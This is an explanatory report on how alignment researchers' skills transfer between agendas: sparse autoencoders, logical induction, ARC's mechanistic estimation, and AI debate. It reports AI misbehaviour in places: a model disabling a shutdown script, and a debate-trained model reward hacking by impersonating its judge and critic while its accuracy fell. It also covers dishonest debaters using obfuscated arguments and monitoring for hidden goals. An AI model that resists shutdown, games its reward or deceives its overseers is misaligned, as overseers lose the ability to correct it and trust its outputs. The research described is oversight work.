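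Much of the team's new work still used model internals. When Google DeepMind advertised jobs on a new applied interpretability team, it asked for machine learning engineering and hands-on experience of interpretability research. The case therefore shows that probing and steering remain useful when SAE training stops, but not that they would help someone in agent foundations. The projects that used no internals, such as the investigation of why Gemini disabled a shutdown script, are better evidence that the team's experimental skills carry over, but there are few of them, and the team chose them as examples of success.

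### Objections to the change of direction

In a comment on the December account, Richard Ngo doubted that researchers should choose work by asking how it will help within ten years. Ngo wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would make possible, and that open curiosity produces many of the most important discoveries. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The team had already conceded in its account that the objection might be right and that part of the field should follow its curiosity. But the team thought that too many researchers were already doing so, and that an additional researcher would achieve more on practical tasks.

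In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who had led the work on the 16-million-unit SAE, defended the original goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao argued that safety methods are more likely to keep working on very different future systems if people understand why they work, and that progress towards this understanding can be measured. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. By 2025, Gao's team could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

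One critic replied that full understanding is unattainable because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. An explanation of one behaviour would also have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model contradicts it. Gao's examples come from models that the team trained from scratch to be easier to understand, so they don't yet show that the approach works on existing models. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that each is partly right.

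Another risk is that teams judged by practical results will give up work that produces only understanding. Google DeepMind answers that a practical test can measure understanding directly. In an auditing game, for example, researchers look for a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model.

The outcome of this argument will affect how useful SAE skills are. If Gao is right, experience with sparse training may gain new uses, because Gao's newer models have sparse connections instead of sparse activations. But a specialist would still have to learn to train whole language models. Supporters of both approaches have therefore shifted some effort away from standard SAEs.

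### Where SAE research stands in 2026

The most damaging result of 2026 is that partly random SAEs score almost as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. On Gemma 2 2B, they obtained these scores:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
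| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Match between descriptions and units | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts from a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is realistic, four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

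The comparison with random SAEs is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds, because the SAEs in the version with limited movement could still learn a lot. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That allows a component of up to 0.6 in a learned direction, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The results show that good standard scores don't guarantee a good SAE, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing.

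Trained SAEs showed a clearer advantage in a different test. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses their units to match terms that mean the same thing in different databases. On biomedical terms, the SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than a random encoder of the same size and sparsity, on a scale where 1 means that the right match always comes first. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE can work well without having features that other researchers could reproduce.

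Developers continue to use SAEs in audits. In the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried SAE features as a practical tool alongside other interpretability methods. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features include "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Investigators can use such features to form hypotheses about why the model did something, which is the use Nanda still recommends.

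Google DeepMind also released new SAEs after deciding to do less research on them. Its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) presents SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models behave.

Free collections of trained SAEs reduce the need for people who can train them, even within interpretability. A researcher studying Gemma 3 can download an SAE and spend the time on experiments instead. Companies still have to train SAEs for their unreleased models, so the skill probably keeps most of its value there, in jobs that also require very large-scale engineering.

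## Logical induction and proof-based research: what remains useful elsewhere

Researchers in agent foundations are skilled in proof and definition, and logical induction, their best-known work, uses nearly all of these skills. They seldom train a model, so they don't have the data handling, probing and steering skills that SAE specialists can take to another agenda.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

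Ordinary probability theory works for facts that nobody has observed yet, such as the result of a coin toss, but it works badly for facts that people could calculate and haven't. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real mathematicians and computers need a sensible probability for the digit before they have calculated it.

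*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method based on a stock market. Each day, a theorem prover adds newly proved statements to a list. For every statement, the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell. It must be efficiently computable, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also depend continuously on prices, so a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly.

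A trader's position has a value under each way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with the list so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

### A trader that exploits incoherent prices

In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, a theorem prover will eventually prove "A or B" but can never prove either A or B by itself. The market prices A at 20 cents and B at 30 cents, and a trader buys ten shares of each for $5.

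| A | B | Value of the shares | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | $20 | $15 |
| True | False | $10 | $5 |
| False | True | $10 | $5 |
| False | False | $0 | −$5 |

A proof of "A or B" rules out the last row. The trader then profits by at least $5 without knowing which statement is true.

If the prices never change, the trader can make the same purchase every day. Suppose the proof arrives on day 30. Before then, the trader's worst possible position is a loss of $145, on day 29. From day 30 the trader is certain to be at least $150 ahead, and this guaranteed profit grows by $5 a day, so the trader exploits the market. To prevent this, the two prices must add up to at least $1 in the long run.

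A trader can also adjust its order to the size of the error. If the two prices are p and q dollars, it can buy 1 − p − q shares of each statement whenever that number is positive. At 20 and 30 cents, it buys half a share of each for 25 cents in total, and the shares will be worth at least 50 cents. Its guaranteed profit is (1 − p − q)² dollars a day, which shrinks to zero as the sum of the prices approaches $1.

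### How the algorithm sets each day's prices

Traders' orders depend on prices, and the algorithm has to choose prices that take those orders into account. This circularity is hardest to handle for a statement such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would satisfy them. But their orders must change continuously with the price, so at some price they neither buy nor sell.

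For many statements at once, the construction uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. A continuous function that maps a cube of any finite dimension into itself must leave at least one point unchanged. Here each point is a set of prices, and the function adjusts every price by the trader's order:

new price = old price + number of shares the trader would buy

Sales count as negative purchases, and the function keeps the result between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. For the trader in the last example, prices of 20 and 30 cents become 70 and 80 cents. At those prices it stops buying, so they are a fixed point, as is any other pair that adds up to at least $1.

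The algorithm searches for an approximate fixed point at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so the trader's total gain over all days is at most $1.

To defeat every efficient trader at once, the algorithm combines them into one. It numbers the traders and makes a version of each for every whole-dollar budget b, with the trades scaled down so that it can never lose more than b dollars. Trader number k with budget b gets a weight of 2^−(k+b) in the combination. With these weights, the losses of all the versions add up to at most $2. Since the combined trader gains less than $1,

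2^−(k+b) × (gain of trader k with budget b) < 1 + 2 = 3

Trader number k, with a budget of b dollars, therefore gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. The criterion requires only that this bound be finite. For trader number 100 with a budget of $5, it is about 10³² dollars, so the guarantee allows prices to be badly wrong for an extremely long time.

### What the method achieves

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices converge to limits that satisfy the laws of probability. The prices can also become accurate before proofs are found. If an efficient program can generate a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if proving it would take far longer. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

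But no computable rule can give, for each theorem, the day after which its price will stay above a chosen target below $1, such as 99 cents. Such a rule would let a computer decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.

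### Which of the skills have uses elsewhere

Someone who wants to extend this work has to master five skills:

| Skill | Use in logical induction | Where else it has weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computability and complexity | Listing all efficient traders; proving limits on how fast prices converge | Oversight theory, ARC, cryptography |
| Self-reference | Pricing statements about their own prices | Other agent foundations work, cooperation between programs |
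| Fixed-point theorems | Setting each day's prices | Game theory, economics |
| Convergence proofs | Showing that prices settle and learn patterns | Statistics, learning theory, ARC |
| Judging definitions | Choosing the criterion | Possibly every agenda |

Self-reference is the most agenda-specific of these. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes its use in studying programs that can read each other's source code. FairBot, for example, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be "both copies cooperate". If a proof of S exists, both copies will find it and cooperate, and the system can verify this from their code. By Löb's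 theorem, the system can therefore prove S, so both copies cooperate.

Levine wants to know how long the proofs must be for two real programs with limited time to cooperate in this way. Answering this requires using self-reference and complexity together, but very few alignment jobs involve the question.

Convergence proofs carry over more easily. Many methods in statistics and machine learning combine the outputs of many predictors and give more weight to those that do well. Garrabrant and colleagues' traders don't have to predict anything and can profit just by finding an inconsistency, but many of the proofs use similar techniques. Fixed-point theorems are standard in economics, so a theorist may find more use for them outside alignment than within it.

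### Later research on logical induction

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) explains that using a logical inductor's probabilities to choose the action with the highest expected reward fails because the agent has to judge what would happen if it took actions that it doesn't take. In one example, an agent can take 50 cents for certain, or an option that pays $1 only if the agent's own program chooses the 50 cents. An agent that knew its own choice in advance would always prefer the other option, which is a contradiction.

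Their solution is to let strategies compete in an auction. Each strategy recommends an action and promises a reward. The highest bidder determines the action, pays what it promised and collects the actual reward, so strategies that promise too much run out of money. In the example, the agent learns to take the certain 50 cents. The researchers kept the idea of efficient competitors with limited wealth but replaced the search for a fixed point with an auction.

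Demski worked at MIRI, while the other two were computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University. They published at a conference on rationality and knowledge that had accepted *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version of the original paper. The skills are therefore useful in academic decision theory and game theory too. Levine suggests another use, in which a program estimates, before finding a proof, whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate.

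### The end of MIRI's agent foundations programme

The 2016 paper's five authors all worked at MIRI, but MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team in 2024. In its June newsletter, MIRI said its leaders doubted the work would produce significant results in time. They had considered giving the team a different focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided that "parting ways made the most sense". They also praised the team's "stellar work". In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been unemployed for over a month and was applying for grants and jobs.

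This decision is separate from an earlier failure at MIRI. MIRI's 2024 strategy update quotes its 2020 judgement that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That push was a different programme from agent foundations, which MIRI went on supporting on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

By the end of 2024, MIRI had shifted its focus to public communication and policy. One reader of the strategy update wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could make the same shift, since the new work might require quite different skills. The team's closure is weak evidence about the value of its skills, because MIRI's stated reason was lack of time.

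### Moving to the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is probably the closest match for someone who has worked on logical induction. Paul Christiano, who founded it in 2021, is a co-author of the FairBot theorem. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if the model has never done so in a test. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that these estimates have to be "mechanistic", meaning that they come from analysing the network itself, without assuming that it behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs.

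A problem about prime factors illustrates the difference. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 530 scores of +1 and 470 of −1, a total of 60. Sampling estimates the average as 60/1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic estimate might start by assuming that the scores balance out and are unrelated to one another. The 1,000 known scores are then no evidence about the rest, which are expected to average zero, so the estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. That could be badly wrong if the assumptions are false, but ARC expects that in such cases there is a structural reason that a better estimator could use.

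The Alignment Research Center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. In 2026 its researchers achieved this for one simple type, wide networks with random weights. Their method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method estimates the average output without running the network, and beats sampling both in theory and in practice. The researchers are now trying to extend it to trained networks, which the paper calls essential for practical use.

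A logical induction researcher would recognise much of ARC's approach. ARC treats a probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, such as 50% for "the trillionth digit of π is even". Complexity theory is also useful. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from its code than from its behaviour. If a network's workings could be hidden like this, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless, so ARC plans to record structure as it appears during training.

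The main new subject to learn is the probability theory of large networks, including cumulants, which are numbers such as the mean and variance that summarise a distribution. The researcher would also have to get used to a stricter standard of success, because logical induction only requires errors to vanish eventually, whereas ARC has to beat sampling with the same amount of computation. Testing whether a method does this requires some programming, but little of the usual interpretability work. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC says that its explanations are for an algorithm to use, and may be as large and incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

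Experience in agent foundations isn't required. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit at the invitation of a physics postdoc, Mike Winer. ARC also thinks it can give academics separate problems, such as extending ARC's method to another type of network. A theorist could try such a problem before applying for a job.

### Moving to oversight theory or empirical work

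Complexity-based oversight theory, which includes the theory of debate, is also fairly close. Trying to prove that honesty is a winning strategy resembles Garrabrant and colleagues' proof that no efficient trader can beat the market. But the traders have limited computing power, while oversight theorists often have to assume that the AI systems are much more capable than their judge. The newcomer would need to learn interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, and the game theory of several competing systems. They would also need a realistic model of a human judge's mistakes. This might take months for a researcher who knows complexity theory well, and would take longer for one who mainly knows computability theory, which ignores running time. Knowledge of self-reference would probably be of little use.

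A theorist would lose the most by moving to empirical work. Apart from general habits such as looking for counterexamples, hardly any of the five skills helps to fix a training run or build an evaluation. The theorist would have to learn machine learning engineering and experiment design almost from scratch, and would compete with people who already have both skills.

Some of Levine's open problems could serve as a first step into experimental work. In one, the researcher programs two simple agents that search for proofs about each other, and records how long a proof they must be able to search for before they cooperate. Another starts from Richens and Everitt's theorem that if an agent keeps performing well when its environment changes, anyone who knows its goal can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices. The proof assumes unlimited, exact knowledge of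 how the agent would choose, so Levine suggests measuring how much accuracy the reconstruction loses when observations are limited. A theorist has an advantage in these experiments but won't learn from them how to train a large model.

### Is defining vague problems the most portable skill?

Garrabrant and colleagues began their work on logical induction with 17 informal requirements for good reasoning about mathematics, which philosophers and others had proposed over several decades. No computable method can satisfy certain combinations of these requirements. The researchers designed their criterion to meet only two, that the method be computable and that nobody can exploit it in practice, and then proved that it also meets ten others. They had to give up some of the rest. Someone trying to define "goal" or "deception" for an AI system could work the same way, by collecting what people want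 from the definition, finding the contradictions and deciding what to drop.

Other agendas also need definitions. Levine gives the example of a content recommender that should benefit its users. If its developers don't define "benefit" and instead measure time spent on the platform, content that angers or addicts users can score well. ARC admits it has no clear definition of "mechanistic". It also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this as a precise conjecture. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

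A definition that is excellent in one agenda can be useless in another. The logical induction criterion concerns infinitely many days, so no finite record of prices can show that a market violates it. An evaluator needs a definition they can check with a few thousand test questions. Garrabrant and colleagues also knew about decades of failed attempts to solve their problem, while a newcomer to interpretability or evaluation lacks comparable knowledge of the new field. Mathematical skill alone doesn't seem to be enough either, since ARC has many mathematically trained people and still lacks definitions of its own central terms.

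Skill at finding flaws in other people's definitions probably carries over quickly, because one good counterexample is enough. Proposing a better definition depends much more on knowing the new agenda. No one appears to have tested this, but a hiring lead could do so by giving a theorist a vague term the team uses and the team's current way of measuring it. The theorist would first look for a case where the measurement gives the wrong answer, then propose a definition the team could test with its existing data. For a move to ARC or oversight theory, complexity theory and convergence proofs are a safer basis for estimating how much carries over, because the same theorems apply there.

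## Designing debate protocols: what remains useful elsewhere

Debate research includes proofs much like those in agent foundations, but it also includes training large models and running experiments on people. The skills researchers can take from debate to another agenda depend on which of these they have done.

### The game and the theory behind it

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The paper's central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training AI systems to win debates should make them honest, even on questions that the judge couldn't answer alone. Irving and colleagues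 accepted that only experiments could test the claim in any particular setting.

Complexity theory shows what debate could achieve under ideal conditions. Suppose the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, and H(q, x, y) is 1 if it sides with Alice on question q after she says x and Bob replies y. Alice can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Each extra turn in a debate lets the judge settle questions with one more "there is" or "for every". Working alone, the judge can answer only questions in P, which a program can solve in polynomial time. With evidence from a single AI system, the judge can also settle questions in NP, whose answers are easy to check once found. With two perfect debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long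 it takes.

One of Irving and colleagues' examples, counting primes, shows how a judge can settle a long argument by checking one step. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice says 173. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and gives 97 for the numbers below 512 and 76 for the rest. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 75 primes, so he challenges the 76. Alice divides it between two smaller ranges, Bob challenges one of them, and after ten divisions in all they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether that number is prime. A debate about the roughly one billion numbers below 2³⁰ needs only 30 divisions.

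### Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

Bob wins that debate because he always knows which half contains the lie. The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters don't, and a dishonest one can exploit this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice claims that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. Bob knows from a fast test that she is wrong. But Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. To know which range to challenge, Bob would have to factor the number, and nobody has published a fast way to do that. This is called an obfuscated argument because both debaters know that it has a flaw, but neither can find it. Such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments on debate.

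The main advantage of debate is that the judge sees only a small part of the argument, and this would be lost if the debaters wrote out the whole argument in steps that a judge could check. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

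Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If the judge could check the subclaim that Alice picks, her reward would be

reward = d × (truth − Bob's probability)

Here truth is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, and d is +1 if Alice said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average reward is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high". Her average reward can be positive only if she knows something that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

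Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities this good, on average, with computing power comparable to Alice's. However, their bound on Bob's computing power includes a large factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step. Going from two subclaims to four multiplies the bound by 128.

The new rules make Alice's task harder when she is honest, because Bob can assign a probability of 0.9 to each of ten true subclaims and insist that one of them must be false. The protocol therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ should be small. A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10, because a single error in a randomly chosen subclaim makes each subclaim wrong 10% of the time but the conclusion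 wrong every time. If 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works, two of those eight must be wrong to remove the majority. That is a quarter of them, so ρ = 4.

With three levels of subclaims, the reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is 1/256 if ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ = 10. Rewards that small might be hard to train on. If a true argument has no stable version, the protocol rejects it, which is safe but doesn't help the overseer. The theorem doesn't show how many of the questions people want to ask have stable arguments.

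### Experiments with human judges

An experimenter needs questions that have a known answer but that the judge can't answer alone. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) created such questions by hiding a text from the judge. They chose difficult questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

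The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and most of the debates were between people. Judges received an hourly wage whatever their results, but competed on a leaderboard for the best average score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives the right answer 50% and stops at once scores −1, while one who reaches 80% after continuing twice scores −0.42. The rule rewards judges for reporting what they believe and for stopping when more argument is unlikely to help.

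The baseline was consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
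| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

Human debate was the only setting in which judges scored better than they would have by guessing 50% and stopping immediately. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges did better than when it argued for the right ones. Experiments with weak debaters can therefore make consultancy look safer than it is. The human comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers added consultancy only in June, four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time.

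More recent experiments test judges who already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten little-known subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words, with no hidden text. The table shows judges' accuracy before and after the debate.

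| Experiment | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments and consultancy didn't, but Carro and colleagues' judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Their debate group also started ten points below their consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

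*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric could sway judges. It used AI debates about detective stories in which one side had longer speeches, needless jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The uncertainty range is about 3 to 14 points, and none of the four tricks had a clear effect by itself. The study included only debates in which a trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less.

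Much of the skill in running such a study is making sure that people read carefully. Liu and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 400 people through Prolific, an online research platform. They paid $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus 50 cents for the right verdict. They excluded 31 people who failed a question about the story or read faster than 400 words a minute. The payments came to at most $2,000 before fees, so such an experiment costs far less than training a large model.

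### Training AI debaters

The main problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) was keeping the two debaters evenly matched. The Google DeepMind team trained one model to play both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

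When the researchers trained Alice without Bob, she learned to deceive the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, a failure called reward hacking. With Bob present, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers.

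Getting this result took a lot of adjustment. In early runs Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, but the limit also kept Bob from fully explaining subtle errors. They cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. A ready-made critic that wasn't trained alongside Alice gave no benefit. When they weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solutions. They believe that without such limits on the players, debate training will usually end with a debater exploiting the judge.

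Kenton and colleagues report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate without training improves verdicts only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Checking for this advantage before a long training run is a useful habit in any work that uses one model to supervise another.

### Three skill sets within one agenda

| Skill set | Typical task in debate research | Likely uses in other alignment work | Likely uses outside alignment |
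|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | Proving that an honest debater can win with limited computing power | ARC's estimation problems | Cryptography, checking work done by untrusted computers |
| Human-subject experiments | Recruiting judges and measuring what changes their minds | Testing how far AI helps or misleads people | Psychology, product research |
| Multi-agent training | Setting rewards and keeping debaters balanced | Oversight and control work that uses reinforcement learning | Training commercial models |

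Complexity theory carries over well to subjects with the same mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's strategy with online gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, and their stability condition matches a known measure from the study of yes-or-no functions. Specialists can also contribute to debate quickly. The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because the definition of stability was flawed. Three university researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error, corrected it and became co-authors. Their example is evidence about moving into debate theory, but someone moving out would use the same mathematics.

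The methods of human-subject research depend even less on debate. Preregistration, attention checks, fair pay and balanced groups matter in any study of how people use AI. An evaluator might use them to test whether a model's advice makes novices more capable or just more confident. People evidently bring these skills from other sciences, since Carro and colleagues include researchers from the Paris Brain Institute and a neuroscience laboratory in Buenos Aires. The skills are of little use in interpretability or agent foundations, where experiments seldom involve human participants.

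Training debaters is close to ordinary model development. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Kenton and colleagues used as their baseline, is also a way to train commercial models. Someone who can recognise reward hacking in transcripts and repair an unstable run could use both skills on many teams. Experience of balancing two opponents applies in fewer places, but it should help in control research, where one model may learn to attack a monitor while another learns to defend it.

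Two debate researchers may therefore have opposite prospects when they change agenda. If a company closed its debate project, a researcher who had trained debater models could probably join another reinforcement learning team within weeks. A theorist at the same company might have to find a new employer, because few other teams there would need proofs. The theorist would have the advantage at ARC, where the trainer might struggle. The trainer's job may need a mix of skills closer to that of reinforcement learning jobs in other agendas than to that of the theorist's job on debate.

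Some people have more than one of these skill sets. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, for example, is an author of both the prover-estimator paper and the debate-training experiment. Such a researcher can choose between two groups of jobs. A hiring lead may not be able to tell which skills a candidate has from a list of debate papers, and so should ask what the candidate did on each one.

### Knowledge tied to one protocol

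Debate researchers also learn many rules that are useful only in debate. Michael and colleagues hid each speech until both debaters had finished, because the dishonest one often took longer to write and the judge might have noticed. A third of the judges' mistakes in their debates came after the judge had ended the debate too early, which suggests requiring an extra round. Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time, since speaking second can be an advantage, and swapped the order of the arguments to cancel out any effect of position. Prover-estimator debate has its own rules, such as how fast rewards should grow from one round to the next.

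Detailed knowledge of a debate protocol takes time to acquire, and much of it would lose its value if the field adopted a different one. A 150-word limit that suited one critic and judge might be unnecessary with a stronger judge. A catalogue of the ways debaters evade questions is useful to almost no one except people designing the next version of debate.

But some of the knowledge behind these rules carries over. A judge's preference for long answers can distort any evaluation that uses a model as the judge, so evaluators also benefit from knowing how to detect and measure it.

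### What employers and funders ask for

AI companies mainly want people who can train and test models. Google DeepMind's August 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, describes debate as a training technique and lists "amplified oversight", the company's term for using AI to help people supervise AI, among its hiring priorities. It gives a salary of $174,000 to $253,000 plus equity. The team's leaders, Farquhar and Shah (2026), write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that they have no single type of recruit in mind and that some will be more like engineers and others more like scientists.

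The team in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* job advertisement builds systems that review code and monitor AI agents' actions, and uses the resulting data to train later models. The description of the team doesn't mention debate, but someone who has trained models to debate could do much of this work, while a complexity theorist would have to learn most of it.

Demand for theorists comes mainly from public funders and non-profits. In its *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda, UK AISI asks for formal guarantees and impossibility results about oversight protocols. The institute's chief scientist invited complexity theorists who had never worked on safety in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, a message to users of the proof-checking language Lean (Irving, 2025). But the institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, and only 60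 grantees were announced. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

Resolution may be the largest new employer of debate theorists. Irving founded the non-profit with colleagues from UK AISI and the alignment research group Timaeus, and it is the fourth employer where he has worked on debate. It plans to combine complexity theory with experiments on debate and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution invites applications from theorists, experimenters and engineers, though $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. It wants experienced researchers and doesn't plan to train people who need a lot of mentoring. Some of its jobs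 replace jobs at UK AISI, so the job market for debate theorists has grown by less than its hiring plans suggest.

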